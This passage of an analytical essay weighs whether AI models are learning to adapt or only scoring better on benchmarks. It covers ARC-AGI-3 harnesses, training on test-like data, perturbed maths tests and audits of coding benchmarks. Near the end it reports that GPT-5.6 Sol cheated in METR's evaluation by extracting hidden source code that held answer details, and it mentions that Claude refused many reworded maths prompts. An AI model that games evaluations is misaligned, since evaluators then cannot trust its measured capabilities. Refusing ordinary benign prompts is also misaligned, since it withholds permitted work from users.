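Astra's recordings, by contrast, show that it invented a compact notation for each game to track positions, the effect of each control and the order of planned moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes these notes as unusually precise. In a separate test where Astra could run its own code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze, then others to fight guards and predict how patrols would move.

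The number of actions is the most direct evidence of faster learning. With a different harness, which lets it keep its earlier reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and about 52% fewer per level on average. Models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do, whereas ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to win.

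The comparison leaves out the cost of computation. Astra needed little experience of each game but a great deal of computation to learn from it. That run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game if it covered the 55 semi-private games, compared with roughly $13 per attempt for ARC Prize's human testers.

These results contradict any claim that the adaptability of leading models has stopped growing. They don't show how adaptability depends on scale, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the size of its models or the computation used to train them. At the end of October 2026, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the September figures, which predate GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

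### What a model remembers between moves

Astra's second score, 99.9%, comes from the harness that retains its reasoning. ARC Prize calls this the Provider Adapter harness because it uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long conversations.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and short notes, but it had to work out much of the game again each turn. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the history holds at most about 42 pictures,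 while a single later level can take even a person around 50 actions.

OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and, when the history grew too long, received a summary of the older part instead of losing it (a feature called compaction). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its models do well with its own software, but ARC Prize also found that the settings matter when it tested Astra on the semi-private games.

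| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Higher reasoning settings barely helped Astra when its earlier reasoning was retained, but they helped a lot when it wasn't, presumably because the model then had to reconstruct its understanding at each move. Oddly, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

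ARC Prize defends the simple harness because it treats all companies' models alike, and because a general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The Standard scores are therefore better for comparing models with each other. The other harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since a human player does not forget every thought after each move. The 37-point gap between Astra's best scores therefore measures how well the model copes with losing its memory, not whether it can learn a game.

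Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built one around a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one of those games, but the score stayed at 0% on a game outside that group. The researchers had supplied much of the strategy, which did not carry over to the other game.

In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to supply a general method of learning instead. Their harness has the model write a program that predicts what each action will do. It runs the program on every earlier move and reports any wrong predictions so the model can correct the program. The model then uses the program to search for a plan, and the harness stops the plan as soon as the game behaves unexpectedly. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games this way, compared with 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding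 software.

The full harness scored 72.9% in a test on the ten hardest games with a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Replacing the program with ordinary notes lowered the score to 58.8%, and removing the check during play lowered it to 52.4%. The designers could study these public games, so the results are weaker evidence than scores on the private ones. Still, they suggest that models often fail at organizing and testing their observations, even when they could express the rule.

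### A general gain or practice on similar games

The simplest reading of the 2026 scores is that models have become much better at learning unfamiliar games. The games in the official test were private, and ARC Prize built them to differ from the public ones. DiG-bench, a test from August 2026, adds some support. It uses text games in which the player has to discover hidden rules about strings of letters and symbols. Zeng and colleagues report that Astra won 19 of the 21 public games using a basic harness at its maximum reasoning setting, so its ability to discover rules is evidently not limited to coloured grids. But the strongest model in the benchmark's original tests had already won 71.4% of games, so the improvement on DiG-bench may be much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

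The second reading is that developers trained their models on similar puzzles. Something like this probably happened with the earlier tests. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or saying which number stood for which colour. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the training data contained many ARC puzzles, though they cannot say how much this raised the scores. Even if the test tasks are secret, a developer can have a model generate and solve huge numbers of new puzzles in the same style, then train on the successful solutions.

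For ARC-AGI-3, the main evidence comes from Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, which suggests it recognized the type of game. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considered this pattern consistent with training on puzzles of the same kind.

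Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Both therefore accept some general improvement, but how much of the jump from 7.8% to 30.2% it explains remains unresolved.

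The timing is weaker evidence of deliberate practice than it first appears. The Decoder notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format became public. But ARC Prize had released three sample games in July 2025, eight months before the full launch, and the leading models in March 2026 still scored below 1%, so knowing the format was clearly not enough. Deliberate practice remains plausible for Opus 5, because developers may have taken the test more seriously once it was official, and Anthropic has not explained the gain. Astra has no published Witness result that would allow the same comparison.

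Chollet and colleagues offered a third account in January 2026, before the rise began. They argued that reasoning models work reliably only when the training data covers the subject well enough and there is a way to check answers. Human reasoning, in their view, does not depend on knowledge of the subject in the same way. On this account, a jump in scores means that training now covers a new area, while areas outside it remain as hard as before.

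This fits the results from Witness and the earlier near-zero scores. It is less clear what knowledge the games require, since ARC Prize excluded language, numbers and familiar symbols from them. Models may be turning an unfamiliar game into a problem they know well. Astra wrote its notes in a kind of algebra and built route-finding programs when it could, and training covers both mathematics and programming thoroughly. If models do adapt this way, broad knowledge would make adaptation possible, and the contrast between knowledge and adaptability would be somewhat weaker.

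The account is also hard to test because nobody measures coverage separately from performance. One can always say that training covered the areas where a model succeeds and not those where it fails. Abnar and colleagues' use of similarity to explain image transfer had the same weakness. A useful test would estimate how close a range of new tasks are to the training data, by some independent measure, before comparing the models' scores.

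### Using a rule in more than one way

Even a correct answer to an unfamiliar puzzle may not show that a model has learned the rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this with the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Besides producing the usual output grid, each model had to use the same rule in five other ways:

- **Definition:** write a program that carries out the rule.
- **Classification:** judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it, with no mistakes.
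- **Generation:** make up a new pair that follows it.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks it.
- **Inversion:** start from an output and find an input that would produce it.

The five models produced the right output grid for 63% to 89% of the tasks, but passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58%. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score for output grids, at 63.4%, but passed all five tests on 38.6% of tasks. MiniMax M2.5 produced the right grid for 72.9% of tasks and passed all five tests on 20.6%.

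Much of the drop occurs because a model has to succeed five times instead of once, just as it has to meet many criteria in CL-bench. Beger and colleagues therefore compared different tests with repetitions of the same test, using 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had earlier passed everything. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for one test repeated five times. Requiring a model to apply a rule in different ways reveals additional weaknesses, but the difference is modest.

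They also found that when a model had written a correct program for a rule but then got one of the other tests wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. This low figure is less informative than it seems, because a correct program disagrees with most wrong answers anyway. The model also did each test in a fresh conversation, without seeing the program it had written. The result confirms that a model can state a rule correctly once and misapply it another time, but this could be ordinary unreliability.

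Scores were far lower on P-ARC, a set of 50 new tasks that Beger and colleagues made by hand. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the tasks. The team judged these tasks to be somewhat harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the difference. Only two or three colleagues tried each task, and they produced only the usual output grid. Without human scores on the five tests, we can't tell how far the models fall short of people.

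The study also used mostly low reasoning settings and models from before scores rose on ARC-AGI-3. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 0.5% or less on that test. Their results are a poor guide to how Astra would perform. P-ARC is now public, so repeating the study fairly with newer models would require another set of unseen tasks, this time with people also taking all five tests.

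## Familiar benchmarks compared with fresh and altered ones

Models did much worse on Beger and colleagues' handmade puzzles, which were a fresh version of a familiar test. Researchers have made similar comparisons for exam questions, mathematics and programming. Among models released up to mid-2024, newer ones scored well above older ones trained with as much computation, but most of this lead disappeared once all the models had been trained on the same kind of task. Familiar benchmarks therefore exaggerated how much more adaptable the newer models were. Larger models, however, kept their advantage after this extra training.

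### Higher scores without better adaptation

The plainest cause of a misleading score is a leaked answer, which a model may recall although it could not have worked it out.

A model can also learn the kind of task a benchmark uses without seeing the benchmark's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task, and they do not regard it as cheating. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which trains a classifier to recognize documents that resemble benchmark examples, then keeps the best-matching 10% of the pretraining tokens.

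Benchmarks can influence training even if developers do not deliberately add data that resembles them. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of pretraining data by comparing the benchmark scores of trial models. This method favours data that helps on those benchmarks, and when a developer tries many mixtures, the best score will also be partly due to luck.

This kind of practice can teach a model a real skill, such as answering multiple-choice questions, without helping it learn unfamiliar tasks faster.

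### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested how much of recent progress came from such practice. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, roughly when developers began to report putting task-like data into pretraining. The main tests were MMLU and GSM8K, the set of school word problems. To compare models fairly, they fitted

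A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the computation used for pretraining and r is the score from guessing. Models do no better than guessing until log C reaches c, and α is the slope after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at the same computation.

For example, if r is 0.25, α is 0.2 and c is 22, and logarithms are to base 10, an older model trained with 10^23 operations scores 45%. The values of α and c are invented. If θ is 0.073, a newer model trained with the same computation scores 52.3%, and the older model would need about 2.3 times as much computation to match it.

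The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. They also tested the fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks without changing the fine-tuning data.

| Benchmark | Lead of newer models, in points | Size of the gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
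| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Only the last two gaps remained statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice questions did not match these tests closely enough. MMLU-Pro offers ten possible answers per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four answers, fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. But the experiment does not rule out that newer models really are slightly better at hard problems.

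Two further experiments support practice as the main explanation. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned copies of older models to recreate the newer models' lead. The copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to that lead, and the difference between the copies and the originals again vanished once both had the same further practice.

The second experiment changed only the format of the questions. Researchers usually score ARC, the set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by checking which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the models instead had to pick from a list of answers in the prompt, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU to the continuation format reduced their lead there from about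 7 points to less than one. Leaked answers would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better mainly at multiple choice.

### What equal fine-tuning measures

Training several models on the same new data and comparing the results is also one of the five ways to measure adaptability. On MMLU and GSM8K, models from 2024 reached about the same level after fine-tuning as models from 2023 with equal computation. By this measure, the newer models were no more adaptable, although their benchmark scores had risen. This result supports the claim that adaptability grows more slowly than benchmark scores, though it compares successive generations of models at a fixed amount of computation.

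Accuracy after fine-tuning kept rising with pretraining computation. Each tenfold increase in computation added roughly the same number of points, so each additional unit added less than the one before. The formula accounted for 99% of the variation in MMLU scores after fine-tuning, compared with 94% before.

Scores measured before fine-tuning can also hide adaptability. Every model in the Pythia family, which had little exposure to test-like data, scored no better than guessing, so larger Pythia models seemed no better than smaller ones. After fine-tuning, the family followed much the same upward trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Among the older models as a group, MMLU scores rose above guessing at about 10^22 operations before fine-tuning, and at about 6 × 10^20 after fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions.

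The main weakness of this measure is that the models were trained on so many examples that it can't show how quickly each one learned. Two models may reach the same level after 100,000 examples even if one needed only 2,000 to get there and the other needed 50,000. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared newer and older models only after full fine-tuning, so newer models might still learn faster from a few examples.

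Some of the newer models were also harder to fine-tune. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, two OLMo models and the Qwen 2 models got worse when fine-tuned at the usual learning rate, so the researchers had to use a tenth of that rate. This fits the fragility that Springer and colleagues found after long pretraining, although models that already do well also have less to gain from fine-tuning. The difficulty does not account for the main result, because choosing the best learning rate for each newer model changed the MMLU gap by only about one point.

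### Later models and reasoning

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models of at most 14 billion parameters, from six families including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They fine-tuned each model separately for each of 24 benchmarks, on up to 50,000 examples, and kept the best of three learning rates. They then tested whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

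Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Average τ rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it, so benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs instead of 76%. Much of the disagreement between ordinary rankings therefore came from differences in how well the models were prepared for each benchmark.

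Prediction loss on fresh text was a good guide to performance after adaptation. Zhang et al. collected web pages and papers from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For base models, the ranking by perplexity on this text before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (τ = 0.78), but for instruction-tuned models the agreement was much weaker (τ = 0.51). Yano et al. and Han et al. found cases where the model with the higher loss did better after fine-tuning. These results are compatible, since a τ of 0.78 still leaves about 11% of pairs in the opposite order, and both of those teams compared models that were nearly equal.

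Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to models trained to reason about mathematics. Suitable practice data for tests of this reasoning is hard to find, so they used reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself. A model first trains on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the expected form. It then trains on the other questions without their answers, earning a reward whenever it gives the answer that most of its attempts reached.

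Developers reported that their tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 27 points higher on average than the base model. This lead nearly vanished once all the models had been given the same practice. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, stayed ahead. Yue and colleagues had found the same contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation by counting successes over many attempts.

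The size of the effect is uncertain. One Llama base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, while its tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Extra practice is unlikely to have made the tuned version worse, so some of the change may reflect different test conditions. The first score in each pair comes from the original developers and the second from Wang and Heckel, who limited answers to 3,072 tokens. Practising on test questions may also fit the model to those questions, but scores on a held-out half of MATH500 were almost as high as on the half used for practice.

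None of these experiments includes a frontier model of 2026. Fine-tuning models equally requires access to their weights or to a fine-tuning service, and some commercial developers make that access difficult to get. So researchers mostly have to rely on new or altered questions to test the strongest models.

### Altered mathematics problems

The best-known altered test is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple introduced in 2024. They turned GSM8K questions into templates that generate many versions of the same problem, for instance with different numbers. A model that understands the method should solve every version about equally well, but the results varied noticeably between versions. The team saw this as a reason to doubt that higher GSM8K scores meant better reasoning.

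*Towards more rigorous evaluations* criticizes the study's statistics, using it as an example of why researchers should report confidence intervals and test whether a difference could be due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 points, so its scores on two equally hard sets could easily differ by that much. Adding more versions of each question reduces this error less than it might seem to, because versions of the same template tend to be easy or hard together. Changing the numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a lower score may not be due to memorization.

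*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual error bars are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. Each AIME set has 30 questions. If a model solves all 30, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true success rate of 90% would solve all 30 about 4% of the time.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test with 2026 frontier models, using 1,000 questions from 100 templates and error bars that account for similarities between questions from the same template. Some questions included a clause added to distract the model. The models did well when the clause was clearly irrelevant and failed mainly when a reader could reasonably think it mattered, so the failures reflect unclear questions more than weak reasoning. The strongest models now seem to handle elementary arithmetic reliably, but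 the test is too easy to show how well they do on harder mathematics.

Competition problems leave more room for failure. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote problems from AIME and from AMC, an easier contest, and tested 23 models. It measured the drop as the share of the original score that a model lost. Two models from one family allow a comparison by size:

| Model | Test | Original | Altered | Share of score lost |
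|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AMC | 60.0% | 32.5% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | AMC | 70.0% | 60.0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME | 16.7% | 3.3% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | AIME | 26.7% | 10.0% | 63% |

The larger model lost a smaller share of its score on both tests. On AIME, however, it lost more in absolute terms, falling from eight solved problems to three while the smaller model fell from five to one. These counts are very small. RIDE also deliberately makes the problems harder, so the drops reflect both unfamiliarity and added difficulty.

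*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) avoids that problem by changing only the text of AIME questions, in 13 fixed ways. Frontier models were largely unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average and up to 100% under some changes. Open-weight models of 7 to 120 billion parameters also all did worse on later problems when solving several separate ones in one conversation, so size alone did not protect them from this related weakness.

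How far accuracy falls depends heavily on the type and amount of alteration. In *EngiBench* (2025), a test of engineering problems, small changes to wording or numbers lowered average accuracy only from 82.9% to 81.5%. The paper interprets this as a sign of shallow generalization, but a 1.4-point drop is weak evidence for that. Rewriting the same problems as pure mathematics raised accuracy to 89.4%, so extracting the calculation from its context was a bigger obstacle than unfamiliar numbers. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) increased the disturbance step by step and found that most models' accuracy fell roughly in a straight line, and faster when the added material contained numbers. Testing a single altered version measures only one point on that line. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) adds that the size of a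 drop does not reveal how a model failed.

The drop is generally smaller for stronger models, at least as a share of the original score. This is evidence against the idea that the best models get their mathematics scores mainly from memorized questions. It is weaker evidence about adaptability, because a model can solve an altered problem with a known method, without learning anything new.

### Coding benchmarks under audit

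Programming benchmarks are a more current example of how hard it is to interpret a rising or flattening score. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test, has 500 tasks from 12 public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault or missing feature and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could look like diminishing returns.

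OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes much of this to the benchmark itself. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. One hidden test, for example, required a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions. If no model could solve the flawed tasks fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to it. Their slow progress on the benchmark therefore did not show that they had nearly stopped improving.

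OpenAI also found leaks in models from three companies. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact correction for one task. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its solution when given the task's identifier. This recall proves that the models had seen the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. GPT-5.2's success on 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible is stronger evidence that exposure helped. In its reasoning on one of these tasks, the model mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the description did not, and linked that setting to a particular software version. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

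OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer leaks in that benchmark and no model could recite a complete solution. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in which AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken and human engineers judged 34.1% broken.

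Broken tasks can lower a score when their tests reject correct programs, or raise it when their tests accept incomplete ones. The engineers judged overly lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and other faults to be the main problem in about 25%. A model that failed every task in the second group could not score above about 75%, so the leading model must have passed some of them. It might have guessed the missing requirements, inferred them from the surrounding code or remembered them. The rise of 57 points is too large for these flaws to explain easily, and probably includes real progress in programming. It is unknown how much of the rise came from practice on similar tasks.

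Continually refreshed coding tests use tasks that appeared after a model's training data ended, to prevent leaks. If one model leads another mainly because of leaked solutions, its lead should shrink or reverse on such a test. A lead due to practice on similar tasks would survive, because a new bug report has the same form as thousands of older ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore doubt that refreshing a benchmark removes the effect of training on the test task. Their GPQA results support this. GPQA's creators restrict access to the questions to prevent leaks, yet newer models outperformed older ones there too until all the models had practised multiple-choice questions.

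Giving models equal practice would be a better check for coding, but Wang and Heckel's method does not suit coding tasks. It relies on agreement among a model's attempts as a sign of a right answer, which is unreliable when many different programs can be correct.

### One factor behind many scores

If leaks and narrow practice explained most differences between models, scores on different benchmarks would have little in common. They have a great deal in common. Zhang and colleagues put the scores of their 61 models on 24 benchmarks into a table and looked for one number per model that would reproduce as much of it as possible. In this analysis,

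score of model i on benchmark j ≈ m_j + w_j × f_i,

where m_j is the average score on the benchmark, f_i is the model's general factor and w_j is how strongly that benchmark depends on it. The factor accounted for 70% of the variation in ordinary scores and 86% after equal fine-tuning. Among Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%. Models with more pretraining computation tended to have a higher factor. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rests on a similar idea, as it combines many benchmarks into a single measure of capability.

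This is good evidence that scale improves more than a few familiar skills. The factor describes how well models do after equal fine-tuning, and a model that adapts well to one of these tasks usually adapts well to the others.

But a common factor cannot show how fast adaptability grows. Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on an old benchmark and 10%, 14% and 15% on a new one. The models rank in the same order on both, and the correlation between the scores is 0.94. The first 20-point gain on the old benchmark accompanies a 4-point gain on the new one, but the second accompanies a gain of only 1 point. A strong correlation is therefore compatible with sharply diminishing returns.

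The choice of models and benchmarks also favours finding a single factor. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any test will separate the smallest from the largest. Differences between two frontier models may follow a different pattern. Zhang and colleagues also required benchmarks to have at least 1,000 training examples, and left out six because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Leaving these out was reasonable for comparing rankings, but it removed some of the tasks that models had trouble adapting to.

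Most of the remaining benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of language and knowledge, which are very different from unfamiliar games such as those in ARC-AGI-3. The result may not extend to such games, since in image research, ImageNet accuracy predicted transfer to other web pictures far better than to Fang and colleagues' specialist images.

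## What the evidence implies for forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress extend a past trend in test scores until it reaches the level of human work. If models are worse at learning new things than their scores suggest, such forecasts predict automation too early. Forecasters have good reason to treat the ability to learn as a separate uncertainty, because models do much worse at open-ended research than at tasks a computer can check. But nobody knows how many years this should add to a forecast, and AI systems that are still poor learners might help researchers close the gap.

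### The argument from learning on the job

The case for later dates starts with benchmarks, which mostly contain tasks that a model can complete from its initial instructions. Much paid work requires learning on the job. A new employee may spend months learning an employer's routines, clients and past mistakes before becoming really useful. If models cannot learn this way, or improve at it more slowly than at benchmarks, a high score is weak evidence that they are ready for the job.

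The AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did much to popularize this argument. In June 2025 he called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Continual learning means building on earlier knowledge as new experience arrives. Commercial models do not do this across conversations, because their weights do not change during use. OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel several months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

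Patel also points to how much data models need. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. He doubts that training has become much more efficient in recent years and attributes most progress to more and better data.

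These figures describe pretraining, however, and a model that needed a huge amount of training data might still learn a new job quickly. Patel raises this objection himself in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, so the important question is how well a model learns within a session. If the prompt could hold six months of work experience, developers might never need to update the weights.

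At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of full-time work produces about two million words. That is roughly 200 times the length of an average CL-bench input. The models that Dou and colleagues tested often ignored or misused material even at the shorter length, so more room in the prompt would not have been enough for them to use six months of material. Later models may be better.

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed to the steep cost of scaling as a different reason to expect slower progress. Progress should slow once developers can no longer keep multiplying their spending, whether or not adaptability lags. More recently, he has also written about the limits of what models can do. In an essay quoted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he accepts that AI models are beginning to automate mathematical proof but sees "very little evidence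 that they can ask powerful questions".

### Small gains in reliability

Flattening benchmark scores are weak evidence that AI is becoming useful more slowly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how tiny improvements on single steps can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives the longest task it completes at that rate:

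H = ln(s)/ln(p).

At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes tasks of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9%, the length rises to about 693.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

The model in the last row can complete tasks ten times as long as the model in the row above it can. On a test of single steps, however, their scores differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the test would appear to have reached its limit.

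Sinha and colleagues assume constant, independent errors and no self-correction only to illustrate the point, and real results differ. Under the formula, the task length at a 50% success rate is always about three times the length at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports lengths of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 11. This comparison is rough because the lengths are in human working time, not steps, and come from many different tasks. But it suggests that independent errors at a constant rate do not explain all the failures. Some tasks may contain a part that the model usually cannot do, even if it makes few errors on the rest.

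A model's limited ability to learn could restrict how much it gains from greater reliability. Suppose a task has 693 ordinary steps and also requires the model to learn something unfamiliar, which it manages 30% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy on each ordinary step, the model completes the task 15% of the time. Raising that accuracy to 99.99% increases the success rate to 28%, but no further improvement on the ordinary steps can raise it above 30%.

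Sinha and colleagues tested reliability separately from knowledge and planning by supplying both in the prompt. Models received a list of short words, each with a number, and had to keep a running total as new words arrived. Among Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, though with at most four sizes per family, the researchers did not try to fit a scaling law.

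The models also became less accurate as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later. Larger models were no less prone to this. People usually improve with practice, so a model that gets worse as it repeats a task seems poorly suited to learning on the job. However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Reasoning also let models do much longer calculations within a single answer. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, both with at least 80% accuracy.

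The study is a good argument against inferring slow progress from flattening scores on short tests. It does not address the argument about learning on the job, because it was deliberately designed to leave the models nothing new to learn.

### What the trend measures capture

The best-known trend in task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR's original study found that this horizon doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling time of about four months for the plot that METR has just replaced.

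This trend matters a great deal to forecasters. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, calling the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A forecast that extends the graph accounts for adaptability only as far as METR's tasks require it. Some long tasks probably do, since people may need hours to understand an unfamiliar program. But Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a workplace, tasks depend on one another, goals change, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did a job well.

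By 2026, the test also had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well. Most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, according to a February progress report by METR (2026). METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but that only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

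In METR's (2026) June evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer to one task. METR found more cheating of this kind than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of the values reliable. These estimates therefore could not show whether progress on long tasks was speeding up or slowing down at that point.

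METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR researchers did not consider any of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

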